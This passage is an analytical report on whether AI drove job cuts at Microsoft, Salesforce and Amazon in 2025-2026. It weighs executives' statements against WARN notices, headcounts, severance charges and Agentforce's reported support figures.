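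Nadella has been less definite than Coleman about the future. On a podcast in late 2026, the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz asked him whether the voluntary offers could give way to AI-driven layoffs. Nadella answered that he wished he could promise it would "all be the same" but could not (Arshad, 2026, *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company*). He said he wanted Microsoft's roughly 200,000 employees to flourish and even grow in number, but that they would "have to be configured in different ways". He added that not every part of the company had "got the memo" about AI, and that people who felt stuck in such a team could leave.

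Nadella held up the team behind Cowork, an AI agent in Microsoft's office software, as a model. It has 11 developers, who direct AI agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product", he said at a conference in November. This is a much stronger claim than the one he made about AI-written code in April 2025. But Cowork is a new product with no older team to compare it with, and Nadella did not say how many developers it would have needed without the agents. A small team building something new also has little in common with the thousands of people who maintain Windows or run data centres.

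Microsoft's profits have kept rising through the job cuts. It made more than $36.6 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion in the quarter to September 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Shares Jump 5% as Azure Growth Boosts Quarterly Earnings*, 2026). Its last published annual headcount, 223,000, predates the 4,800 layoffs of July. Eligible staff in the United Kingdom have until 9 December to decide on the exit offer, and those who accept will leave on 31 December (Ingham, *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*, 2026). If 3,000 people accept worldwide, the two reductions would bring the total to about 215,000, before counting new hires and ordinary departures.

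## Salesforce, September 2025: 4,000 fewer customer support jobs

On a podcast released on 29 August 2025, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said his company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI was handling half of its conversations with customers. By contrast, Microsoft's executives either left AI out of their explanations for job cuts or played down its part.

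Salesforce makes software that companies use to track their customers and sales. It also sells Agentforce, the AI system Benioff credited. In early September, news outlets widely reported his remark, often as 4,000 layoffs. The company spoke of unfilled vacancies and internal transfers but gave no numbers that add up to 4,000.

### What Benioff said and the period he meant

Benioff made the remark in The Logan Bartlett Show's *Marc Benioff (CEO, Salesforce) Predicts Half of Conversations Will be With AI* (2025). He said he had been able to "rebalance" his support staff and had "reduced it from 9,000 heads to about 5,000" because he needed "less heads". A year earlier, he said, 9,000 people would have been dealing with customers, but now "50% are with agents, 50% are with humans", according to Burleigh (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*.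 The episode's full title presents the even split as a prediction for the following year, although Benioff described it as having already happened.

Support staff fell 44%, from 9,000 to 5,000. Salesforce had 76,453 employees in January 2025, according to Stocknear's *Salesforce Inc. (CRM)*, so the 4,000 jobs were 5.2% of its workforce.

It isn't clear when the number of support jobs began to fall. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* placed the fall in the previous eight months, which would mean since the start of 2025. Benioff compared the number with "a year ago". The process had started by December 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that Salesforce was beginning to move support agents into sales and account management. That month Benioff also forecast that the company would have fewer support engineers in 2025, according to a summary of another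 podcast, Recall's *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024).

SaaStr's undated article *The Last Generation of Human-Only CEOs* suggests that most of the fall came late. It still puts the number of Salesforce support agents at 9,000 when AI had taken part in just over half a million customer conversations, a total the company passed between February and May 2025. If the 9,000 was up to date, Salesforce removed 4,000 support jobs in about six months or less. But Benioff may have been repeating an old figure.

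### How Agentforce handles a support request

Salesforce introduced Agentforce in the autumn of 2024 and put it on its own help website early in 2025. Agentforce is a set of AI agents, meaning software built on a language model that can carry out a task in several steps. Salesforce (2026) describes the parts of the system in its annual report. Suppose that a sales manager at a customer company can no longer open a report she used yesterday. In outline, Agentforce would deal with her request like this:

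1. It searches Salesforce's help articles and other documents for passages that bear on her question. It can also look up her company's live data, as far as its permissions allow.
2. The language model writes an answer based on those passages. This makes it less likely to invent something than if it relied only on what it had learned in training.
3. If the problem needs more than advice, the agent can act through Salesforce's other software, for example by restoring her access to the report. Fixed rules set by the company limit what it may change.
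4. If it can't solve the problem, the software passes the case to a suitable support engineer, with a summary so that she doesn't have to start again. Benioff said an "omnichannel supervisor" helped the AI agents and the people work together.

The annual report says Agentforce can do the third step for the businesses that buy it. For Salesforce's own help website, the report mentions only answering questions from company documents and automating "simple and repetitive tasks". Agentforce may therefore have mostly explained things there rather than changed customers' accounts.

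### The company's results and what they leave out

Salesforce published several figures for the help website. The first two rows below come from its quarterly results, released in February (Salesforce, 2025) and May (Salesforce, 2025). The July row comes from *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass* (Kahn, 2025), and the August row comes from the podcast, as quoted in *AI Agents Drive 4,000 Job Cuts in Salesforce Support Division* (Morgan). The last row comes from an undated Salesforce article about its first year with the system.

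| Date | Conversations or requests handled | Share resolved | Other result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| February 2025 | 380,000 | 84% | 2% of requests needed a person |
| May 2025 | 750,000 | not given | Support cases down 7% on the year |
| July 2025 | over 1 million | 85% | Support costs down 17% |
| August 2025 | 1.5 million | not given | Satisfaction about the same as with people |
| A year after launch | 2.6 million | 63% | Satisfaction about the same as with people |

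Salesforce gave these rates without defining "resolved". In February, 84% of conversations were resolved and 2% of requests needed a person. The other 14%, or about 53,000 conversations, seem to fit neither description. Some of those customers may have found the answer elsewhere, given up, or come back later by phone.

The resolution rate later fell to 63%. If Salesforce measured it the same way throughout, the share of conversations that Agentforce failed to resolve rose from 16% to 37%. Customers may have been bringing it harder questions, or Salesforce may have adopted a stricter measure.

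By May, Agentforce had handled 750,000 requests, but the number of cases reaching the support department was only 7% lower than a year before. Most of those requests were probably questions that would never have gone to a support engineer. Customers with simple questions could already search the help pages, and many of them would now ask Agentforce instead. If staffing fell in proportion to cases, a 7% drop would remove 630 of the department's 9,000 jobs. Cases may have fallen much further by August, but Salesforce gave no later percentage.

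Similarly, the half of conversations that Benioff attributed to AI was likely much less than half of the work. He said that support staff had also handled 1.5 million conversations in the same period. If their number fell steadily from 9,000 to 5,000, it averaged 7,000, and each person handled about 214 conversations in eight or nine months, little more than one per working day. People who deal with one request a day are presumably working on long technical problems, whereas a chat with an AI agent may take two minutes.

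The satisfaction scores are hard to compare for the same reason. A customer looking for a setting is easier to please than one whose sales data has disappeared. Equal scores would be better evidence that the AI matches human staff if Salesforce had sent similar questions to both.

The 17% saving can be consistent with the 44% fall in staff because staffing averaged 7,000 people over the period, 22% below its starting level, and the AI system costs money to run.

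### How many people were laid off, moved or not replaced

When reporters asked about the 4,000 jobs, Salesforce said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases and that "we no longer need to actively backfill support engineer roles". Backfilling a role means replacing someone who has left. The company said it had also moved "hundreds of employees" into professional services, sales and customer success (helping customers get more out of the software).

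Salesforce spokeswoman Annie Vincent said the reductions were worldwide and that some came from unfilled vacancies or from staff finding other jobs in the company. Daily Herald's *Automation comes for tech jobs in the world capital of AI* reports that when asked how much of the reduction came from layoffs and how much from attrition, she said only that Salesforce continuously assessed its structure. The company also declined to say what had happened to the thousands of workers it had not redeployed, according to iAfrica. Morgan found no filing or press release confirming 4,000 layoffs.

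Unfilled vacancies and transfers could hardly account for the whole reduction. Even if the "hundreds" of transfers numbered 900, the other 3,100 people would have had to leave voluntarily within eight months, from a department that averaged 7,000. At that rate, two-thirds of the department would resign or retire in a year, which is very high for skilled technical jobs. So Salesforce probably laid off a good number of support staff, unless the fall took much longer than eight months or Benioff's 9,000 included outside contractors.

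Few of those layoffs appear in US records. Layoff Tracker lists three WARN notices from Salesforce for 2025, covering 508 workers:

- 153 in San Francisco, effective 25 April
- 262 in San Francisco, effective 3 November
- 93 in Seattle and Bellevue, in Washington state, effective 3 November

Only the first group had left by the time of the podcast, so the notices account for at most 153 of the 4,000 jobs, or just under 4%.

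The 262 San Francisco layoffs became public within days of the podcast, and some coverage linked the two. But the notice lists 161 of the jobs in technology and product, 97 in general administration and four in sales and distribution. Semjonova concluded in *Salesforce Lays Off 350+ Employees Across San Francisco, Washington State, and Ireland* that the layoffs were probably not part of the support reduction. A software engineer among those laid off told the Daily Herald he wasn't sure AI could replace him so easily.

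WARN notices don't cover staff abroad, and Salesforce has support engineers in other countries. The company's spending on layoffs suggests that many more than 508 people left with a payment. It recorded $36 million in restructuring costs from February to April 2025 and $586 million for the full year to January 2026. Most of that went on severance, benefits and what the company calls employee transitions, but some was for closing data centres. Split among the 508 workers, $586 million would be more than $1 million each. In the year to January 2024, after announcing about 8,000 job cuts, Salesforce recorded $988 million. The $586 million is therefore large enough for several thousand departures, but it covers the whole company, and the share for support staff can't be separated out.

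Salesforce's total headcount rose by 6,881 in the year to 31 January 2026, to 83,334. Much of the increase came from buying Informatica, a data-management company, in November 2025. Informatica had 5,200 employees at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Informatica Inc. (INFA)*. Without them, Salesforce grew by roughly 1,700 people, or 2.2%. If support lost 4,000 jobs during that year, the rest of the company must have gained about 5,700.

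The accounts don't show the saving Benioff described, either. Salesforce includes support staff's pay in its cost of subscription and support revenue, and that cost rose from $6.2 billion to $6.8 billion. The company attributed the rise in its total cost of revenue mainly to higher employee-related costs and the cost of delivering its services. If the reduction was complete by the end of August, support had about 2,800 fewer people on average over the financial year. At an assumed $100,000 each, that would have saved nearly $300 million. The saving could still be real, but only if it was outweighed by increases in the other costs on the same line, which include other employees, data centres and more than two months of Informatica's costs.

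In April 2026, LatestLY reported that Salesforce had given a different explanation, describing the 4,000 roles as a planned redeployment, mainly from support to sales, and not as new layoffs. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own article about the transfers. There, Salesforce again said it had redeployed hundreds of support engineers and left other roles unfilled. The lower figure is more believable because Salesforce wrote the article to show how well it looked after its staff, and so had good reason to give the highest number it could defend.

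The best supported account is that hundreds of people moved to other jobs in the company and the remaining 3,000 or more jobs ended through departures and layoffs. Salesforce has not said how many there were of each. Because it made no formal announcement, it is also unclear whether Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted the 4,000 as AI-attributed cuts.

### What Benioff had said earlier in 2025

In July, weeks before the podcast, Kahn asked Benioff whether he was moving customer support workers or shrinking the workforce. "I'm constantly moving people around and reshaping the company," Benioff replied. He also complained of "scary narratives" from executives who talked about big AI layoffs. If the support department had been shrinking since January, thousands of its jobs had probably gone by July.

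He also argued that AI was too unreliable to replace people outright. He said language models were "maybe 50% or 60% accurate" on their own and 90% accurate with Salesforce's data, which still meant that someone had to check their work. "The humans are not going away," he said. He added that if AI could replace people wholesale, somebody would have to explain to him how.

These statements don't strictly contradict the podcast. Software that is right 90% of the time can answer many easy questions and leave the rest to people, and a department can shrink a lot without a mass layoff if the company stops replacing those who leave. But a listener in July would not have guessed that Salesforce was cutting one of its departments nearly in half. Benioff was reassuring people about jobs in the July interview, while on the podcast he was telling an investor what his product could save.

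Benioff also said that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce. He didn't explain how the company measured this, and the figure has the same weakness as Nadella's percentage of AI-written code. Some of the work AI does is new. Benioff said on the podcast that Salesforce hadn't called back more than 100 million potential customers in 26 years because it lacked the staff, and that AI agents were now holding more than 10,000 sales conversations a week. If ten salespeople make 100 calls in total and an AI agent makes another 100 that nobody had time for, AI is making half the calls without replacing anyone.

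Salesforce had already cut more than 1,000 jobs in February 2025, according to Layoffcheck's *Salesforce Layoffs*, a list compiled from press reports and legal filings. At the time it was hiring for roles connected with Agentforce, and laid-off employees could apply for openings inside the company. Bloomberg couldn't establish which divisions the cuts affected. Some of the jobs may have been in support, so adding them to the 4,000 could count some people twice.

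By July, Benioff had stopped hiring additional software engineers, support staff and lawyers, but he was still recruiting salespeople and customer success staff. Kahn explained that customers needed a lot of help to build AI agents that worked. This demand for help helped create other jobs at Salesforce, even as the technology reduced the need for support engineers.

### Doubts about the claim and the company's replies

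Benioff calls Salesforce "customer zero" for its own products. Being able to tell buyers that it needs 44% fewer support staff gives Salesforce a powerful sales pitch, which it needed. Its shares had fallen 26% that year by early September, when it published a sales forecast that disappointed investors. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, on a venture capital firm's website, suggested that the cuts could also reflect pressure from an activist investor, a shareholder who pushes a company to change, often by cutting costs. Salesforce says in its annual report that it has reduced its workforce to improve its profit margin, a goal it would have had without AI.

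Others doubted that the software was good enough. In *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*, Mitchell (2025) reports that a former employee wrote a widely shared LinkedIn post calling Salesforce's AI "not ready for primetime" and accusing Benioff of lying. Some observers expected Salesforce to end up like Klarna, which reportedly had to ask marketing, engineering and legal staff to answer customers' calls after relying too heavily on AI.

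Critics also pointed to ServiceNow, a rival software company that had kept its headcount steady even though its AI agents were handling 75% of support queries, a higher share than Benioff claimed for his. The two companies may count queries differently, but the comparison suggests that AI alone doesn't determine how many people a company employs. When AI takes over routine questions, a company can cut staff or keep them to give more help to a growing number of customers.

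Analysts raised the matter on Salesforce's earnings call in early September. "It's hard for everybody to get their head around what's possible," Benioff answered. He argued that competitors would struggle to match the results because Salesforce had developed its product faster, other executives were talking "absolute nonsense", and people were afraid of change. His answer did not cover how many people had been laid off or how the company knew that AI had made their jobs unnecessary.

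Salesforce addresses the accuracy problem partly by technical means. Its annual report describes Agentforce as combining a language model with "deterministic logic", fixed rules that give the same result every time. For example, the model might interpret a customer's request for a refund, while a rule decides whether the customer is entitled to one. This limits the damage from a wrong guess but doesn't guarantee that the explanation the customer receives is right. If Benioff's 90% accuracy figure applied to whole conversations, 150,000 of the first 1.5 million would have contained a mistake.

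Even so, the evidence that AI replaced workers is stronger at Salesforce than at Microsoft. Salesforce named a system that was in use, said which work it did, and stopped filling vacancies in customer support. Agentforce probably removed the need for some support engineers. The evidence that it replaced 4,000 is weaker, because the only published measure of the work still reaching support engineers had fallen by just 7%.

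### Further cuts and hiring in 2026

Salesforce continued to lay people off in 2026, but in much smaller numbers, according to public records. Layoffcheck lists a round in February without giving its size. In March the company gave notice of 51 layoffs at its San Francisco headquarters, according to Singla's *Cloud Software Provider Salesforce to Lay Off 51 in San Francisco*. Another 86 took effect there in August, as The Executive Brief's *Salesforce cuts 86 jobs as it buys back $50B* reports, and LayoffTracker's *Salesforce Inc* lists 74 more in October. The three notices cover 211 jobs.

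A shortage of money does not explain these cuts. Salesforce's net income rose from $6.2 billion to $7.5 billion in the year to January 2026, and in February its board authorised $50 billion in share buybacks. The company had also agreed to buy 13 businesses in about 13 months.

Salesforce said that it was adding thousands of jobs in sales and professional services. Its article on redeployment describes some of the people who had moved from support to other jobs. Kristen Chuck, who had spent more than eight years in technical support, became a "success architect", telling product developers what customers and support engineers had learned. Ankita Piludaria moved to a team in India that persuades customers to renew their contracts. She had to learn about pricing and revenue targets, but her technical knowledge helped when customers gave a fault as their reason for leaving. Salesforce chose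 these success stories, which show that some support engineers could do the new jobs but not how many applied and were turned down.

Salesforce had closed 29,000 Agentforce deals by the end of January 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and the product was bringing in revenue at a rate of $800 million a year. Southwest Airlines, one of the customers named in the annual report, used it to resolve 20% of its 20 million yearly service requests without human help. That is well below the 63% on Salesforce's own help website, which suggests that other companies can't assume they will match Salesforce's rate.

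The 4,000 figure is still cited without the company's qualifications. In August 2026, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, used it as an example of AI already affecting customer service jobs, in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times. She said company boards were increasingly ordering managers to automate "vast swathes" of customer service because they see it as a cost and it employs so many people.

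## Amazon, October 2025: 14,000 corporate jobs and two explanations in three days

On 28 October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs, a category that excludes warehouse and delivery work. Many news outlets presented the cuts as a result of AI, but two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told financial analysts that the reason was the company's culture. Salesforce's chief executive, by contrast, had claimed a larger role for AI than his company would confirm.

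Jassy had raised both issues before the cuts. He began a campaign to reduce layers of management in September 2024, and in June 2025 he predicted that AI would shrink Amazon's office staff.

### Jassy's order to have fewer managers

In a note to employees in September 2024, Jassy wrote that Amazon had hired so many people over the previous six to eight years that it had "understandably added a lot of managers" and, with them, more layers of management. He complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". He also wrote that employees in charge of projects had become reluctant to make recommendations because they expected someone higher up to decide.

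He told each member of his senior leadership team to raise the ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. He also set up a "Bureaucracy Mailbox" for complaints about needless rules and ordered office staff to return to the office five days a week from January.

A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean layoffs. Suppose that Amazon's 350,000 office staff included 50,000 managers, or one for every six other employees (the ratio is invented). A 15% rise would mean 6.9 employees per manager. Amazon could reach that ratio by dismissing about 6,500 managers, or by moving about 5,700 into jobs where they supervised nobody, which would leave total headcount unchanged.

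Amazon met the target on time, according to the financial news service Benzinga (2025), which cited a report in Observer. If so, the October 2025 cuts went beyond the original goal. Amazon did not announce a new ratio with them.

The 2024 note mentions generative AI only in a list of newer businesses that were doing well, alongside satellites and health care. Jassy didn't use it as a reason for having fewer managers. The note is the best evidence for the explanation he gave in October 2025, because he made the same argument in it 13 months earlier, when he had no layoffs of that size to justify.

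### The June 2025 forecast

Jassy's message of 17 June 2025 was almost entirely about AI. He wrote that Amazon had more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications built or in progress, a small fraction of what it would eventually build. He expected AI agents to take over many routine tasks and planned to introduce them in every business unit and in administrative departments.

As a result, he wrote, Amazon would need fewer people in some of today's jobs and more in other kinds. He wrote that the net effect was hard to know, but that over the next few years "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce".

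Jassy expected total headcount to fall even after new hiring. That is a stronger claim than a forecast of layoffs, since a company can lay people off because of AI and still end up with more staff, as Salesforce did.

He gave little evidence that AI was already doing office work. His examples from inside Amazon were mostly about warehouses, where AI helped to place stock, forecast demand and run robots more efficiently. He also mentioned a rebuilt customer service chatbot and better product pages. Both could replace some work that people used to do, but he did not say how many jobs or hours they had saved. The June note is a clear case of anticipation, one of the four links to AI.

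Jassy also tied AI to his older campaign for Amazon to operate like "the world's largest start-up", with small teams that move fast. He wrote that AI would be "a substantial catalyst" for this and asked employees to work out how to get more done with "scrappier teams". By June he was already presenting AI and a leaner organisation as parts of the same plan, which makes it harder to say which of them led to a particular cut in October.

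### A leak of 30,000 and an announcement of 14,000

On 27 October, Reuters reported that Amazon was planning to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, starting the next day. Three people familiar with the plans said Amazon was making the cuts to reduce its expenses and because it had hired too many people during the pandemic. According to the version in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate job cuts, sources say* (2025), two of them also said that Amazon needed a larger layoff because the order to return to the office five days a week had not persuaded enough people to leave. The company was telling some employees who didn't come in daily that they had voluntarily resigned, which meant it owed them no severance pay.

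None of the reasons Reuters attributed to these sources involved AI. The AI explanation came from Jassy's June forecast and from Sky Canaves, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer. She said the cuts showed Amazon was "likely realizing enough AI-driven productivity gains" to manage with a much smaller staff. She inferred this from the size of the cuts, but a company that had hired too many people could make a cut of the same size.

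The following morning, laid-off employees found emails from Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, in their personal accounts. By then Reuters was describing the cuts as "driven in part by adoption of artificial intelligence", in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Amazon will cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in AI push* (2025). Reuters still mentioned over-hiring and costs. The main new evidence since the day before was a memo Galetti had sent to all employees.

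Staff told Reuters that the cuts affected devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources and Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) had also named logistics, payments and video games. These departments do mostly different kinds of work, so the list fits a general reduction better than one AI system becoming able to do a particular job.

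The 14,000 jobs were 4% of Amazon's corporate workforce and 0.9% of the 1.56 million people it employed at the end of 2024, most of whom work in warehouses and delivery. The October round was about half the size of the previous big reduction, in which Amazon cut more than 27,000 corporate jobs in stages in late 2022 and early 2023. Another 16,000 cuts in January 2026 brought the total for the two rounds to the 30,000 that Reuters had reported.

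### What Galetti wrote

In a memo published on Amazon's website, Galetti began with Jassy's 2024 note and described the cuts as a continuation of that work. She wrote that the cuts were meant to make the company stronger by "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets" and what mattered most to customers.

Galetti mentioned AI only near the end, after explaining the number of jobs being cut, the severance terms and the plans for 2026. "Some may ask why we're reducing roles when the company is performing well," she wrote. She answered that the world was changing quickly. She called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the internet and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster. She concluded that Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership".

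She wrote nothing else about AI by name. She argued that rivals could now develop products faster, and that Amazon would fall behind if too many managers had to approve each decision. She didn't write that AI was doing the work of anyone losing a job, or that Amazon expected it to do so soon. Her argument is the reorganisation link, and Satya Nadella had used much the same reasoning at Microsoft in July.

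Two other phrases could refer to AI indirectly. The "biggest bets" that were to receive more resources presumably included AI, since Amazon was spending more on data centres than on almost anything else. The cuts would then be linked to AI through funding. Galetti also wrote that in 2026 Amazon would look for more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains", and she connected this to what Jassy had said earlier in the year. In his June note, Jassy had used "efficiency gains" for the savings he expected from AI, so she may have been hinting to employees that later cuts would owe more to AI than these did.

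Some reports went further than the memo. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) stated that Galetti had described the cuts as a response to automation and AI, as well as an effort to reduce bureaucracy, which would lead readers to think that machines had taken over some of the work. Galetti never mentioned automation, and her memo said only that AI had made the market more competitive.

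Galetti wrote that Amazon would be "reducing in some areas and hiring in others", with "an overall reduction" of about 14,000 roles. Read literally, this is a net figure, so the gross cut was larger, but most outlets reported it as 14,000 layoffs. Some of the people affected would have stayed at Amazon, because the company gave most of them 90 days to look for another job there and told its recruiters to favour them. The number who had to leave could therefore be higher or lower than 14,000, and Amazon didn't publish it.

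### Jassy's answer to the analysts

Amazon reported its quarterly results on 30 October. On the call with analysts, Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore ISI asked about the cuts and whether AI was making Amazon so much more efficient that it could keep its headcount roughly flat for the foreseeable future.

According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and that AI was not the main cause, "not right now, at least". He attributed the cuts to culture. He said that a company that grows as quickly as Amazon did for several years ends up with many more people and layers. Without anyone noticing, this can weaken the authority of the people who do the actual work. In his view, they should make most of the decisions that the company can easily reverse, which Amazon calls "two-way door" decisions, and everything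 slows down when they have to wait for approval.

Most news stories stopped there, but Jassy went on to talk about technology. He said he didn't know whether being lean, flat and fast had ever been so important in Amazon's history, or perhaps in business generally, given "the technology transformation happening right now". He didn't name AI in that sentence, but he almost certainly meant it.

Jassy had a commercial reason to give AI more credit. Earlier on the same call he had promoted several of Amazon's AI products, including an agent called Transform, which he said had saved customers 700,000 hours of manual work that year. Saying that such tools had replaced thousands of Amazon's own staff would have helped advertise them. Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told Axios that companies were "under a lot of pressure to tell investors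 and boards that they're adopting AI". Jassy's denial went against that pressure, which makes it somewhat more believable.

He also had reason not to attribute the 14,000 job cuts to AI, since doing so would have added to Amazon's political trouble. On the day of the layoffs, Senator Bernie Sanders had called on Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, to answer for the jobs that automation might eliminate. Sanders was responding to a New York Times report that Amazon executives thought robots could replace 500,000 warehouse jobs over time. Two other senators had asked why Amazon was cutting jobs while employing more workers on H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign staff, than any other US company.

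Jassy's account of rapid growth is true of Amazon as a whole. Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) noted that the company grew from about 650,000 employees at the start of 2019 to about 1.6 million after the pandemic. But most of those people work in warehouses and delivery, so the total doesn't show how many office workers or managers Amazon added.

Figures in the same article allow a rough check of whether pandemic hiring explains the cuts. Amazon laid off 10,000 corporate employees in 2022, about 3% of its office staff, which implies an office workforce of around 330,000. It completed its 27,000 cuts in 2023, yet by October 2025 it had about 350,000 office staff. If these rounded figures are close to right, Amazon had replaced everyone it cut and added more people, so pandemic hiring alone can't explain why it had too many staff in 2025. Some of the excess must have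 come from hiring after the first round of layoffs, or else Amazon had decided that it could now manage with fewer people.

### Whether the memo and the call contradict each other

Many readers took Jassy to be contradicting his head of human resources. The four statements look like this when set against the possible links to AI:

| Date | Statement | Reason given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
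| September 2024 | Jassy's note on managers | Too many layers slow down decisions | None stated |
| 17 June 2025 | Jassy's note on AI | AI will make office work more efficient | Anticipation |
| 28 October 2025 | Galetti's memo | Fewer layers will help Amazon move faster as AI changes the market | Reorganisation, possibly funding |
| 30 October 2025 | Jassy's answer to analysts | Growth added too many people and layers, and new technology makes speed more important | Reorganisation |

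The memo and the call are consistent. In both, the aim is fewer layers, and technology is the reason this has become urgent. They differ mostly in emphasis, since Galetti named AI and Jassy denied that it was driving the cuts. His denial contradicted the press's reading of her memo, which was that AI had made the employees unnecessary.

Jassy did not take back his June forecast that AI would reduce the workforce over "the next few years". His "not right now" is consistent with AI causing cuts later.

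Anticipation may still have played a part. A chief executive who expects to need fewer office workers in two or three years has less reason to keep a team that seems slightly too large today. He might honestly describe the decision as removing layers, even if he would have waited or made a smaller cut without AI. Nobody outside the company can rule this out, and perhaps Jassy couldn't say how much difference his expectations made. Replacement has much less support, because neither he nor Galetti named an AI system that had taken over the departing employees' work, whereas Marc Benioff had named one at Salesforce.

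### The quarter's results and the cost of the cuts

Jassy's other denial, that the cuts were "not really financially driven", is harder to accept.

Amazon was making money. Amazon (2025) reported sales of $180.2 billion for July to September, 13% more than a year before. Operating income was flat at $17.4 billion, but it would have risen by about a quarter, to $21.7 billion, without special charges of $2.5 billion for a legal settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and $1.8 billion for severance. Net income rose from $15.3 billion to $21.2 billion, helped by a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Amazon's stake in Anthropic, the AI company.

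Free cash flow, however, fell from $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion in the year to September. This is roughly the cash a business produces minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Amazon's operations brought in more cash than before, but capital spending, net of sales and incentives, rose by $50.9 billion, which the company gave as the main reason for the fall. Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, told analysts that capital spending, much of it for AI, would reach about $125 billion in 2025 and increase again in 2026.

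If each of the 14,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for Microsoft, cutting them would save $3.5 billion a year. That is less than 3% of the $125 billion, so the layoffs could pay for only a small part of the data centres. But it is almost a quarter of the remaining free cash flow, and it would cover the severance charge in about six months. A saving of that size must have been welcome, even if Jassy would have wanted fewer managers anyway.

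Canaves agreed. Besides her point about productivity, she said that Amazon was under short-term pressure to offset its long-term investment in AI. KUOW, Seattle's public radio station, likewise reported in *Amazon cuts over 2,300 jobs in Washington* that having fewer employees freed up money for data centres. Investors also had reason to push for savings. Amazon's shares had risen only about 3.5% in 2025 by the time of the announcement, the smallest gain among the seven largest US technology companies, and in the spring quarter AWS had grown less than half as fast as Microsoft's cloud business.

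The most reasonable reading of Jassy's remark is that Amazon was not in financial difficulty and didn't have to cut anyone. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a link between the job cuts and spending on chips, because a profitable company can still prefer to spend its money on chips instead of salaries.

According to Olsavsky, most of the severance charge fell under technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general administration. He didn't mention fulfilment, the line that includes the warehouses, which confirms that the cuts were mainly to office jobs. Amazon included the charge in a quarter that had ended four weeks before the announcement, so its planning was probably well advanced by the end of that quarter.

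The $1.8 billion averages about $129,000 for each of 14,000 people. If the gross number of cuts was higher, as Galetti's wording implies, the average was lower. With 20,000 departures, it would be $90,000. Amazon then recorded another $730 million in estimated severance for the last three months of 2025. These figures don't show how many people left, because the average payment isn't known and the charges may include other, smaller layoffs.

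Amazon's total headcount doesn't help either, because the published figure combines office and warehouse staff, and ordinary changes in warehouse hiring can easily hide a cut of 14,000. The total rose by 32,000 during the quarter, to 1,578,000 at the end of September.

### Engineers and managers in the Washington notice

As with Microsoft, the best evidence on who lost their jobs comes from the WARN notice in Washington state, where both companies have their headquarters. Amazon's notice covered 2,303 employees, about a sixth of the announced total. Most worked in Seattle and Bellevue, including 361 in one office tower, and more than 100 worked remotely.

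GeekWire went through the list of job titles and found that software engineering was the largest group, with more than 600 jobs, or just over a quarter. More than 500 of all the jobs on the list, or about 22%, had manager-level titles. Amazon also cut recruiters and other human resources staff, along with people in marketing, advertising and legal work.

As with Microsoft, the test of the company's explanation is whether managers lost their jobs at a higher rate than other employees. Managers made up 22% of Amazon's cuts, or about one for every 3.6 other employees. If Amazon normally had more than 3.6 other employees per manager, the cuts left it with a flatter organisation.

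With the invented ratio of six to one, managers would be about 14% of the staff, so a 22% share of the cuts would mean that Amazon did target them. But if managers made up 22% of all 14,000 cuts, the ratio would rise only from 6 to about 6.2. That is less than 3%, whereas Jassy had asked for a 15% increase the year before. Removing layers was probably one aim of the round, but if it had been the only aim, Amazon could have done more of it with far fewer layoffs.

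The evidence supports Amazon's explanation better than Microsoft's. In Microsoft's May notice, managers made up about 17% of the cuts, the same as their share of staff, and engineers made up 41%. Managers were a larger share of Amazon's cuts, and engineers a smaller share. The comparison is not exact, because GeekWire counted manager-level titles, and some of these may belong to product or program managers who supervise nobody. If many do, the true share of managers in Amazon's cuts could be as low as in Microsoft's or lower.

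GeekWire connected the engineering cuts to AI coding tools. Amazon had launched its own, Kiro, in July, and was reportedly considering another, Cursor, for its employees. The timing fits, but Kiro had been out for only about three months, and neither Amazon nor GeekWire gave any figure for how much engineering work these tools had saved. Amazon's notice, like Microsoft's, doesn't give engineers' share of the Washington workforce, so it can't show whether they were cut at an unusually high rate.

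Some of the other job cuts have simpler explanations. A company that plans to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whether or not AI can read job applications. Cancelled products probably explain some of Microsoft's Xbox cuts and may also explain some of the cuts in Amazon's devices and video games businesses, although the job titles alone aren't enough to tell.

None of the 2,303 jobs ended in 2025. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters* quotes the company's filing, which lists nine departure dates between 26 January and 26 May 2026. Amazon gave at least 90 days' notice, although the law requires only 60. The cuts therefore count towards 2025 in tallies of announcements, such as Challenger, Gray & Christmas's, but towards 2026 in tallies of departures.

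Software engineers remained the hardest-hit group, according to GeekWire's mid-2026 review of about 30,000 Amazon job cuts in a year. That weakens the argument that the company was mainly removing managers, but it doesn't show whether the reason was AI, cancelled projects or earlier over-hiring.

### The employees' open letter

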